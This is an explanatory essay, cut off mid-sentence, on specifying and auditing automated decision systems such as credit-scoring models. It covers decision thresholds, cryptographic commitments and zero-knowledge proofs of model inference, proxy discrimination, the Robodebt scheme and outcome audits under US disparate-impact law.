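# Automated decision systems: fixing the rules in advance and auditing the outcomes afterwards

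## Automated decisions and the two ways of controlling them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or a case. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to decide who qualifies for a benefit. An organisation can control such a system in two ways. It can fix the decision rule before the software handles real cases, or it can measure what the software did once it is running. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, calls these "twin modalities" and notes that computer scientists and engineers have long relied on them to judge whether a system meets goals such as correctness, security and privacy.

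### The decision rule

Take a lender that approves or refuses applications for consumer loans. Each application supplies a list of recorded features, x: income, existing debts, missed payments, the amount requested. The software turns x into a score s(x), here an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the applicant will repay, and compares the score with a threshold t. The decision rule is the function

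f(x) = 1 (approve) if s(x) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 (refuse) otherwise.

With t = 0.90, an applicant who scores 0.93 gets the loan and one who scores 0.88 does not. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) uses a more general version of the same idea, a mapping from features to decisions.

People shape f well before anyone applies. The lender gathers records of past loans and picks a target for the score to predict. The target could be repayment within two years or the decision a loan officer would have made. If it is the officer's decision, the model will copy the officers' mistakes along with their judgement. Training then searches for the numbers inside s that best predict the target on those records.

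The threshold is a separate choice. If the lender gains G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, a loan with repayment probability p breaks even when pG = (1 − p)L, which puts the threshold at t = L/(G + L). A gain of 100 against a loss of 900 gives t = 0.90. (The sum holds only if scores agree with observed repayment rates, which is what statisticians mean by calibration.)

Finally, a loan officer may review the result before it reaches the applicant. If the officer nearly always follows the score, f is in effect the lender's decision, but an officer who reads the file and often departs from the score adds a second, unwritten part to the rule.

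Lawmakers disagree about how much human involvement stops a system from counting as an automated decision system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when that output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about lending, and affects the result. They begin on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

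Businesses must comply with California's rules from the same day, the state's privacy agency (CPPA) announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules are narrower, covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a lender's officers do all this, its scoring system falls outside California's definition, but Colorado's still covers it as long as the score sways the result.

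Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also take the wide view. They include any automated output on which a person bases a decision, even in part. They want reviewers to examine everything from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, because problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or its designers' assumptions.

### Hand-written rules, trained models and language models

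How much a lender can fix in advance depends on the kind of software that computes f. With hand-written rules, the lender can fix everything. For example, it might approve anyone whose yearly income is at least four times the yearly repayments and who has missed no payment in two years. There is no training, and f is complete before anyone applies.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that programmers can still mistranslate a policy, or quietly make policy themselves where the text is vague. A fixed form also has no place for facts that nobody foresaw. They cite a system for assessing whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. It had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person who was an amputee.

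A trained model takes its numbers from data. In logistic regression, the plainest type, the score is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)),

and training chooses the weights b. Anyone can read from the weights whether one more missed payment lowers the score, and by how much. Boosted trees add up many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. A deep network passes the features through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, for instance replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the prediction error. There may be thousands of weights or many billions, and a single one rarely means anything on its own.

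Before training, the lender can fix the permitted features, the target and the type of model, but not the weights, which do not exist yet. Kroll considers it a loss that engineers and policymakers do not give a rule whose details come from training the scrutiny they give a rule they write themselves. The lender can partly make up for this by freezing the weights once training ends. The function f is then as definite as a hand-written rule, and the same x gives the same score, even if nobody can summarise why.

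The less readable models are modestly more accurate in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; guessing scores 0.5. The best boosted-tree method, CatBoost, averaged 0.750. Deep networks had long trailed boosted trees on this kind of data, but a recent one, TabPFN-3, reached 0.764. In a separate test with samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and logistic regression, which remains a reference model for regulators and the industry, scored 0.673.

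TabPFN-3 also changes which parts of the decision rule are fixed. Its developers trained its weights beforehand on a large collection of other tables, and the lender never changes them. Instead, the lender supplies its own past loans as examples alongside the new applications. The decision rule f therefore consists of both the network and the table of examples, so a lender that replaces the table changes f without training anything.

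A generative language model is a deep network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It writes by drawing one token after another from the probabilities it computes, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. The lender steers it with a written instruction, the prompt. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by such systems, gives the model the role of a loan underwriting assistant and the instruction "Decide whether to APPROVE this loan application", and has it choose an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. This sets a task and a format but no threshold and no weight for any feature. The lender fixes in advance the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the settings for drawing tokens.

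The notation still applies loosely. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) made a language model answer a mortgage application with A for approval or B for denial, and took whichever token had the higher internal score. Here s(x) is the score of A minus the score of B, and t is zero. Reading the scores directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer, but x is now the whole text of the application, including its phrasing.

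The phrasing of a loan request can change a model's decision. In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)*, the model refused an applicant's request for $73,937 for a vacation when it was written in casual language and approved it when it was written in formal language. Such pairs are picked for their contrast. For one model, flawless English had an average advantage of about 3.5 percentage points over error-laden English. That difference is small for one applicant, but no lender would include it in a written policy.

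Language models are not yet standard as stand-alone credit models, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that they usually perform worse than established methods on tabular data. In a small experiment consistent with this, Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave a 2026 language model 12 labelled examples and asked it to assess 2,000 credit-card clients. It ranked them less well than a random forest, an average of many decision trees (AUC 0.72 against 0.79), although it caught more of the eventual defaulters. When the prompt listed only the eight most important features and added the forest's prediction, the language model's AUC rose to 0.78. The test covered one model, with its extended reasoning switched off, on one dataset, so it is weak evidence of the best that language models can do. It suggests that a lender might well run a trained model and a language model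 in series, and would then have to fix both in advance.

### Specification and outcome audit

A specification sets out the decision rule, or limits on it, before the system is used. The lender might publish all of f, or commit only to keeping race out of x. An outcome audit measures a system's decisions, or their consequences, against a stated standard. An auditor might compare approval rates for women and men, or count how many approved borrowers defaulted.

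Specifying the rule in advance is meant to give people notice and equal treatment. Someone who knows that a missed payment in the past two years means refusal can wait before applying, and two applicants with the same features get the same answer whichever day they apply. Barocas and colleagues connect both benefits to the harm of inconsistent decisions, which leave people unable to plan. An outcome audit is meant to reveal the rule's real effects, which can't be determined from the rule alone because they depend on who applies and what happens to the borrowers afterwards. A lender can exclude race from the features it uses and still refuse one racial group far more often, since a combination of permitted features can act as a proxy for race.

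Neither fixing the rules in advance nor auditing the outcomes afterwards can replace the other. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers, which is consistent but senseless. Kroll separates two questions that people conflate under the word "correct": whether a system follows its rules, and whether those are the right rules. Comparing a system with its specification answers only the first. An audit of a lender's decisions helps answer the second, but its findings arrive after the lender has refused people. The findings also reflect luck as well as the lender's conduct, because a recession raises defaults under both sensible and reckless rules.

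Legal notice can also involve less disclosure than the word suggests. Colorado's act requires a lender to tell applicants that it uses such software, and to describe the software's role within thirty days of a refusal, but it does not require the lender to publish f.

### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Gillis and colleagues divide the life of a system into three stages: *ex ante* (before training), *ex interim* (after training but before deployment) and *ex post* (after deployment). The middle stage sets software apart from human decision-makers, because a trained f is a mathematical object that a regulator can run on test cases before it is used on any applicant. A regulator can seldom inspect a loan officer's judgement before the officer starts work.

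In practice, the stages can overlap or be split between companies. A lender that tries out a model on one per cent of its applicants is testing and deploying it at the same time. When a lender rents a language model, another company has already trained it, so a rule about training data has to bind that company. Gillis and colleagues treat the developer and the user as one firm to keep their framework manageable.

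They mainly distinguish rule timing, the stage that a legal rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone checks compliance. A check can come at or after the stage the rule governs but never before it, since nobody can test a trained model before it exists. With three stages, six of the nine combinations are therefore possible.

| | Check before training | Check after training, before deployment | Check after deployment |
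|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule for the stage before training:** the lender may not use race as an input | The regulator reads the list of planned inputs before it grants a licence | An assessor inspects the trained model's inputs before launch | The regulator inspects the inputs after refusals rise in one group |
| **Rule for the trained model:** predicted defaults must stay under a limit in a simulated recession | Impossible | The regulator runs the simulation before launch | The regulator runs the simulation on the stored model after heavy losses |
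| **Rule for results:** approval rates of two groups may differ only by a set amount | Impossible | Impossible | The regulator measures a year of actual decisions |

As the right-hand column shows, a regulator can combine fixing a rule with auditing results. The ban on using race is a specification, settled before any data come in, but a regulator may not check compliance until the approval figures look wrong. Inspecting a complex model is expensive and counting approvals is often cheap, so the regulator can use the counts to choose which lenders to inspect. Gillis and colleagues work out the saving in a formal model of a regulator and a lender.

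On their reading, American discrimination law already works much this way. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity starts the case, but the outcome depends largely on whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, which is a question about how it was developed. The EU's AI Act similarly lets authorities examine a system already in use for breaches of duties that applied at any earlier stage.

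If regulators wait to audit outcomes, people may suffer harm before anyone looks. Auditing afterwards also depends on records. A regulator who investigates a year later needs the exact model that made the disputed decisions, which the lender may have since replaced. Colorado's act requires lenders to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records needed to show compliance. These records may include version identifiers and change logs. Kroll sets a stricter condition, that outsiders must be able to verify that the records are accurate and unaltered, because a lender that can fake compliance escapes oversight.

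## Specifying a decision rule and proving that it was followed

A lender can let outsiders check that its records are genuine without showing them its decision rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) assembles methods for this from computer science. Its goal is procedural regularity, for which it sets four conditions. The operator of a system, such as a lender, must apply the same rule to everybody. It must settle and record the rule before it knows who will apply. Anyone who has the rule and an applicant's data must be able to reproduce the decision. If the rule uses random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result may control them.

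Even if a lender publishes its rule, applicants still have to trust that the lender applied that rule to their case. Keeping the rule secret can also be reasonable, because borrowers who know the exact formula can change whatever is easy to change, and the score then predicts repayment less well.

### Reading and testing the code

An analyst can read a program's source code to learn what data it takes in and what kind of output it gives. That may be enough to catch a lender that feeds race into its score. Small errors are much harder to spot. The Heartbleed security flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake. It went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code, and commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. Programs also depend on other software, so the same line can behave differently after someone updates a library.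 An analyst learns even less from the code for a trained model, because the code contains the training method but not the resulting weights.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. An application form with 20 fields and ten possible entries in each allows 10²⁰ different applications, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to get through them. A tester who reads the code first can manage with far fewer tests. If the program only compares income with a cut-off of 40,000, for example, the tester needs to try only one income above it and one below. A tester who doesn't know the code can't be certain how the program will treat an untried application, however many others they have tested and however slightly it differs from them. Kroll and colleagues therefore rank testing from the outside, with the code hidden, as the weakest method, but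 the legal scholar Pauline Kim disputes this.

### Proving facts about a program

Software verification replaces test cases with a mathematical proof that covers every input. It proves invariants, statements that hold whatever data the program receives, such as "an extra missed payment never raises the score". Airbus has used verification on flight software, and researchers have verified the whole core of an operating system, seL4.

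Nobody can write a checker that does this for every program. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for all programs and all inputs, whether a run will ever finish. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would finish, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and therefore cannot exist.

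Rice's theorem extends this to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a lending program ever approves anyone. For any program Q, one can write a lending program that first runs Q and, if Q finishes, approves every applicant. This program approves someone exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could always determine whether Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

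These theorems concern procedures that must work for all programs. A lender needs to verify only one program, and can write it to be easy to verify. Logistic regression always stops, and the sign of a single weight shows whether an extra missed payment can raise the score. A checker can examine a decision tree branch by branch. Even a deep network of fixed size finishes after a known number of steps, so a computer could in principle answer questions about its outputs on a finite set of inputs, though the search may take far too long in practice. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should plan for verification from the start, since they may not be able to add it to finished software.

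A verified program still leaves the applicant with a doubt, because the lender may have run a different one on her case.

### Committing to a rule and keeping it secret

A cryptographic commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. One common way to make one is to take the file that contains the rule f, add a long random number k, called the opening key, and run both through a hash function. This is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string:

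A = hash(f, k).

The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that give the same A. It is also hiding, because A reveals nothing usable about f. Without the random key, a rival who suspected that the rule was a plain income cut-off could hash every plausible cut-off until one matched A.

Commitments alone leave a gap. The lender could seal a meaningless file, or "lose" the key when a court asks for it. The court could then assume the worst, as courts do when a party destroys evidence, but it would not know what the rule had been. A zero-knowledge proof closes most of this gap, because it lets the lender prove a fact about the contents of the envelope without opening it. Applied to the lender, the scheme works like this:

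1. In December, the lender commits to its rule and publishes A somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. In March, a woman applies for a loan. The lender computes the decision d = f(x), commits to her data as B and to the decision as C, and gives her the keys to B and C. She opens both and checks that the income and missed payments are really hers.
3. The lender produces a proof that it knows a rule and keys that fit A, B and C, and that the rule in A turns the data in B into the decision in C.
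4. She runs a public checking program on A, B, C and the proof. If the lender used another rule, the check fails, except with a negligible probability.
5. She compares her A with the one that other applicants received. If they match, the lender used the same rule for all of them.
6. If she sues, the court can order the lender to open A and can confirm that the rule inside is the one from December.

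Step 4 is possible even though she never sees f. Most provers for large neural networks rely on a technique called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the technique and its costs. As a toy example, suppose the score is a sum of four products of a weight and a feature, worth 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the lender claims that the sum is 11. If we label the products with two bits, u and v, the formula g(u, v) = 1 + 2u + 3uv gives all four: g(0,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 3 and g(1,1) = 6.

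The lender first adds up over v and sends the line g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 2 + 7X. The checker adds the line's values at X = 0 and X = 1, gets 2 + 9 = 11 as claimed, and picks a random number, say 5, at which the line equals 37. The lender then sends g(5,Y) = 11 + 15Y. The values of this second line at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 11 + 26 = 37, which matches the first line's value at 5. The checker picks another random number, say 4, at which the second line equals 71. The lender then uses its commitment to the products to prove that the single value g(5,4) is 71.

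A lender that claimed 12 would have to send a false first line, and two different lines cross at most once. Unless the random number falls on the crossing, the false claim carries over into the next round, and the last check exposes it. Real systems draw their random numbers from an enormous range, about 2¹²⁴ values in one recent case, so a lender is very unlikely to get away with a false claim by luck. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

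In this basic form, the messages leak some information about the products. Zero-knowledge versions prevent this by mixing in random masks. For steps that are not sums, such as the exponential in logistic regression, the lender proves that each input-output pair appears in a table it fixed beforehand.

The same methods can prove facts about the rule itself. The lender could show that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's recorded sex had been reversed, or that f has any other property that a public examination program can test.

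Cryptography cannot remove some of the scheme's limits. If the applicant's income in B is wrong and she fails to notice, the proof still passes. If a loan officer overrides the software, the proof covers only the software's part. Applicants who pool their forms and results may be able to estimate the threshold, since the proof hides f but the decisions reveal some information about it.

### Random choices that applicants can check

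A lender might approve one in a hundred of the applicants below its threshold at random, to learn whether such applicants repay. A dishonest employee can rerun the draw until a friend is chosen, and nobody can tell afterwards, because any result of a random draw is consistent with the rule.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the software compute all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, the seed. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw and get the same winners. To keep the lender from trying seeds until one gives the result it wants, the software should combine a number the lender committed to earlier, one from an outside source such as a public ceremony, and perhaps one the applicant wrote on the form. The lender must also fix the order of the applications in advance, or it could rearrange them until a friend's application won. A recorded seed can also make a language model's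 sampled answers repeatable.

Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which grants up to 50,000 visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw. Programming errors also led the State Department to announce incorrect results for 2012. Publishing the list of entrants would make the draw easier to check, but some winners face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States. The department could show that it ran the draw properly and still keep the names private by using commitments to the software and the applications, a verifiable seed and a zero-knowledge proof. However, the proof would not show that every entry belongs to a real person, so an official could add fake entries and give their winning places to anyone.

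### What proofs cost for neural networks

A scorecard with a few dozen weights has very little arithmetic to prove. Neural networks take far more computation to prove because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Graphics chips do AI arithmetic in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but proofs need whole numbers modulo a prime, which in some systems are about 256 bits long. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one small training step for a 7-billion-parameter model that used about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

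*DiFR* (November 2025) still described such proofs as impractical for language models. It repeated an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although Sable runs on a newer chip and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

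The table below compares Sable with other recent measurements. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Certified but Private* (2026) covers proofs that a secret network has a property certified by a separate verification method. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor chooses test inputs and the developer proves how well the finished model does on them. The researchers used different hardware and settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

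| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified but Private* | One certified property of a digit recogniser | Two layers of 20 units | 23 s | 1 s |
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2 | 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Solberg's Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
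| *zkLLMPoT* | A result on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

Researchers have also handled a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. On one chip, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens each, or roughly nine seconds per input. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

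By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token. That would suit a lender whose model answers each application with one letter, for approval or denial. A lender that rents its model could also use such proofs to check that the provider had not secretly replaced it. The protocol was verified with the proof checker Lean, but the programs that carry it out were only tested, so they could still contain errors that the tests missed.

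These systems also require the lender to run a different model. A proof needs a function that gives exactly one answer for each input, but on ordinary hardware a network's results can vary with the order in which a chip adds numbers or with how many requests it processes together. Solberg therefore replaced the network with a version that uses only whole numbers. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A lender would have to use this version for its real decisions and test it separately. The lender also could not keep the weights secret for long, because repeated Sable proofs would reveal them after about 20,000 uses. Solberg recommends the current system for models whose weights are public, and for auditors.

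Proofs of training are less advanced. A *VeriLoRA* proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step it covers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days, although a laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* proves only how the finished model performs, so its proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about which data went into the model. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues list proves every step of training a large language model from scratch.

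The lender can show procedural regularity without a proof of training. It can commit to the frozen weights and prove that each decision came from them. A lender that uses TabPFN-3 would also commit to its table of past loans. Some checks take less computation but give weaker guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with an empirical one about the network's internal values.

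### Banning inputs and requiring simple models

A regulator can specify a decision rule more crudely, without cryptography, by forbidding certain inputs, such as race, or by requiring a type of model that people can read.

An input ban is easy to state and check, but permitted inputs can reconstruct a banned one. A hypothetical town has two districts and two ethnic groups, with 100 applicants in each group. Each group founded a credit union in its own district, group 1 in the North and group 2 in the South. Most members of either group who live in the other's district use an ordinary bank.

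| | Credit union | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | 45 from group 1, 5 from group 2 | 5 from group 1, 45 from group 2 |
| **South** | 5 from group 1, 45 from group 2 | 45 from group 1, 5 from group 2 |

A reviewer who looks at one input at a time will find no link to group membership. Half of the applicants from each district belong to group 1, and so do half of the customers of each kind of institution. Together, though, the two inputs identify an applicant's group correctly nine times out of ten. A rule that approves credit-union members in the North and bank customers in the South approves 90 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2. A model trained on the decisions of officers who favoured group 1 can learn this combination. The rule also passes a test that switches the applicant's group and checks whether the decision changes, because the group is not one of its inputs.

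Real data are rarely this neat, but the problem is common. Kroll and colleagues give two examples. Time in a job is shorter on average for women because some leave work to have children, and zip codes can indicate race as well as local conditions that a lender may legitimately consider. Removing every such input would throw away useful information. A prejudiced lender could also choose proxies deliberately and claim to be fair because it obeys the ban on using the protected attribute. Kroll and colleagues add that allowing a model to use the protected attribute sometimes makes it fairer, for instance if it can then treat a short job history differently for women. However, the law often presumes that using the attribute is itself a harm.

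Requiring simple models is more likely to be useful. A regulator might allow only scorecards with ten features, or trees with a few questions. Many systems would need little change. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* observes that plenty of them already use decision trees and similar models instead of deep networks. Staff can read the whole of a simple rule, and applicants can receive an accurate account of it. How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. But a simple rule can still be unfair. The rule for the two districts is a tree with only two questions, and a reviewer who did not know the town's history could read it in full and see no harm in it.

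### Robodebt

If they work as intended, a commitment and a proof guarantee that the rule sealed in A, applied to the data in B, gave the decision in C, but not that the rule was accurate, fair or legal. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments, had a very simple, completely specified rule that was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, described how the scheme calculated debts. The welfare agency compared the incomes that people had reported while on benefits with figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply payslips or other details, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights of the period. It then treated this average as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight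 and calculated a debt from it.

An invented example shows the error. A benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, with no income. She is entitled to the full 500 each time and owes nothing. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100 dollars. By this formula, she received 400 dollars too much in each of the 13 fortnights, so she is sent a bill for 5,200.

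Australian law based the benefit on a person's income in each fortnight, so a yearly average could not establish a debt unless the income had been steady. The Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had raised the problem with averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts claimed from hundreds of thousands of people.

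If the agency had committed to its formula in 2015 and issued a zero-knowledge proof with every debt, the proofs would have passed verification. The woman in the example could have confirmed that the agency had treated her the same way as everyone else whose income it averaged. Finding the fault required comparing the formula with the statute, which the lawyers had already done.

### Inscrutability as a choice of design

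The arithmetic in Robodebt was easy to understand, but the public could not see why officials had chosen it or what advice they had received. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that opacity generally comes from such decisions and power relations, and that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, and somebody judges that it is good enough to use. An outsider can ask for the reasons for that judgement even if nobody can interpret the individual weights. Aircraft makers, for example, give robust guarantees of safety even though aircraft are extremely complex.

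Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. One is through its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the result meets the requirements. The other is through its inputs, outputs and effects. For instance, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Nobody needs to trace the calculation to see that the model is unsound, since clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and borrowers can easily dress up. A lender that examined the model properly would reject it, and Kroll calls it malpractice to put inadequate technology into service.

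The argument is persuasive when applied to organisations. A lender that picks a deep network over logistic regression for a small gain in accuracy has chosen to be harder to question, and it can fairly be asked to defend that choice. The argument helps the individual applicant less. She may learn from the design documents why the lender trusts its model, but not which entry on her form led to the refusal. Kroll accepts this and doubts that explaining single decisions would do much good, because a system can give plausible explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones.

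Kroll also maintains that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, because computers are deterministic machines. Sable supports this claim for a large language model, but when Solberg forced the model to give exactly the same result every time, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 8.3 per cent.

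## Measuring outcomes after deployment

A lender can prove that it applied one rule to everybody and still refuse one group far more often than another. Anyone with a record of its decisions could find this out by counting the refusals in each group. But Kroll and colleagues warn against relying on such audits, partly for technical reasons and partly because American law may stop an organisation from acting on the results.

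An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell why two applicants got different answers. A programmer may have written a special case for one of them, the two may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, or the rule may be very sensitive to tiny differences. Kroll and colleagues mention a study of online advertising in which researchers changed a user's gender and saw different adverts for high-paying jobs. The experiment showed that gender caused the difference, but not how, or whether the same would happen outside the data collected.

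Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code, so good design cannot rule it out. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an employer whose model underrates women could hire some low-scoring candidates at random and update the model with their results. Kim points out that this fails if supervisors rate women unfairly or if harassment hurts their performance. The women hired at random would then get poor ratings, and the new data would reinforce the model's error.

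These positions are compatible. Kim accepts that an audit alone cannot locate the cause of a disparity, and Kroll and colleagues do not claim that good design guarantees fair results. Kim's argument also applies to some audits. An auditor who checks the model's predictions against the supervisors' ratings will find the predictions accurate, because the ratings contain the same bias. Comparing the shares of men and women hired does not require the ratings.

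### Correcting a rule after an audit

The legal argument rests on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009. New Haven had set exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. The city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that harms one group more than another without openly treating them differently. Firefighters who had expected promotion sued and won. The Court ruled that the city had acted on the basis of race, and could do so only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

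Kroll and colleagues infer that an agency would have to pass the same test if it corrected its software's results after finding a disparity. They therefore recommend designing the software to avoid discrimination from the start, which the Court expressly allowed.

Kim thinks this misreads the case. New Haven took promotions away from identifiable people who had prepared for an exam on announced terms. One, who has dyslexia, had hired someone to record the study materials, and another had given up a part-time job. The situation is different when an employer that screens thousands of call-centre applicants a month finds that its software rejects too many people from minority groups and removes an unjustified input. Future applicants were never promised the old version, so nobody loses anything they were entitled to.

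Lower courts have since ruled for employers who changed their methods for the future. In *Maraschiello*, a white police officer in Buffalo had the top score on an old promotion exam and lost his advantage when the city adopted a new one. In *Carroll*, the city of Mount Vernon let a list of eligible firefighters expire while its lawyers reviewed complaints about it. The plaintiffs in both cases claimed discrimination and lost.

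Kim has the better argument about future applicants. Kroll and colleagues' warning fits decisions already made, since an employer that withdrew job offers to improve its figures would be in much the same position as New Haven. The later cases are an imperfect match for software, though. Buffalo had spent more than a year on its new exam, and an expert had told it that the old one relied on a 30-year-old analysis of the job. An employer whose only reason for a change was the group totals would have less to justify it in court. Dropping an irrelevant input is also easier to defend than setting a lower cut-off for one race, which would treat individuals differently because of their race. Kim was describing employment law as it stood in 2017, and expected similar principles to apply to credit but did not examine the credit statutes.

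### Carrying out an audit

An auditor first needs a standard for judging outcomes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for fixed, public criteria, each precise enough that the evidence clearly shows whether it has been met. Most of its authors work for BABL AI, a firm that sells audits. The best-known criterion in American hiring is the four-fifths rule. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but only as a rule of thumb.

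The auditor then collects every decision made in some period, along with each person's group, and calculates the selection rate for each group. If a screening tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold.

Selection rates do not measure whether the decisions were right, so an auditor may also compare error rates. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires that people who deserve a favourable decision have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a lender, these are the applicants who would repay. In the invented example below, we assume the auditor knows who they are.

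| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 600 (75%) | 375 (75%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 40 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 640 (64%) | 475 (47.5%) |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 6.3% | 21.1% |

The lender meets the equal-opportunity standard exactly, but its impact ratio is only 0.74, and approved borrowers in group 2 default more than three times as often. Kim notes that when the groups' underlying rates differ, several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible, so somebody has to choose between them before the audit begins.

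The last step is to work out how much of the result could be chance. Suppose that an auditor wants an 80 per cent probability of detecting a true gap of 30 against 24 per cent, with a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no gap. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

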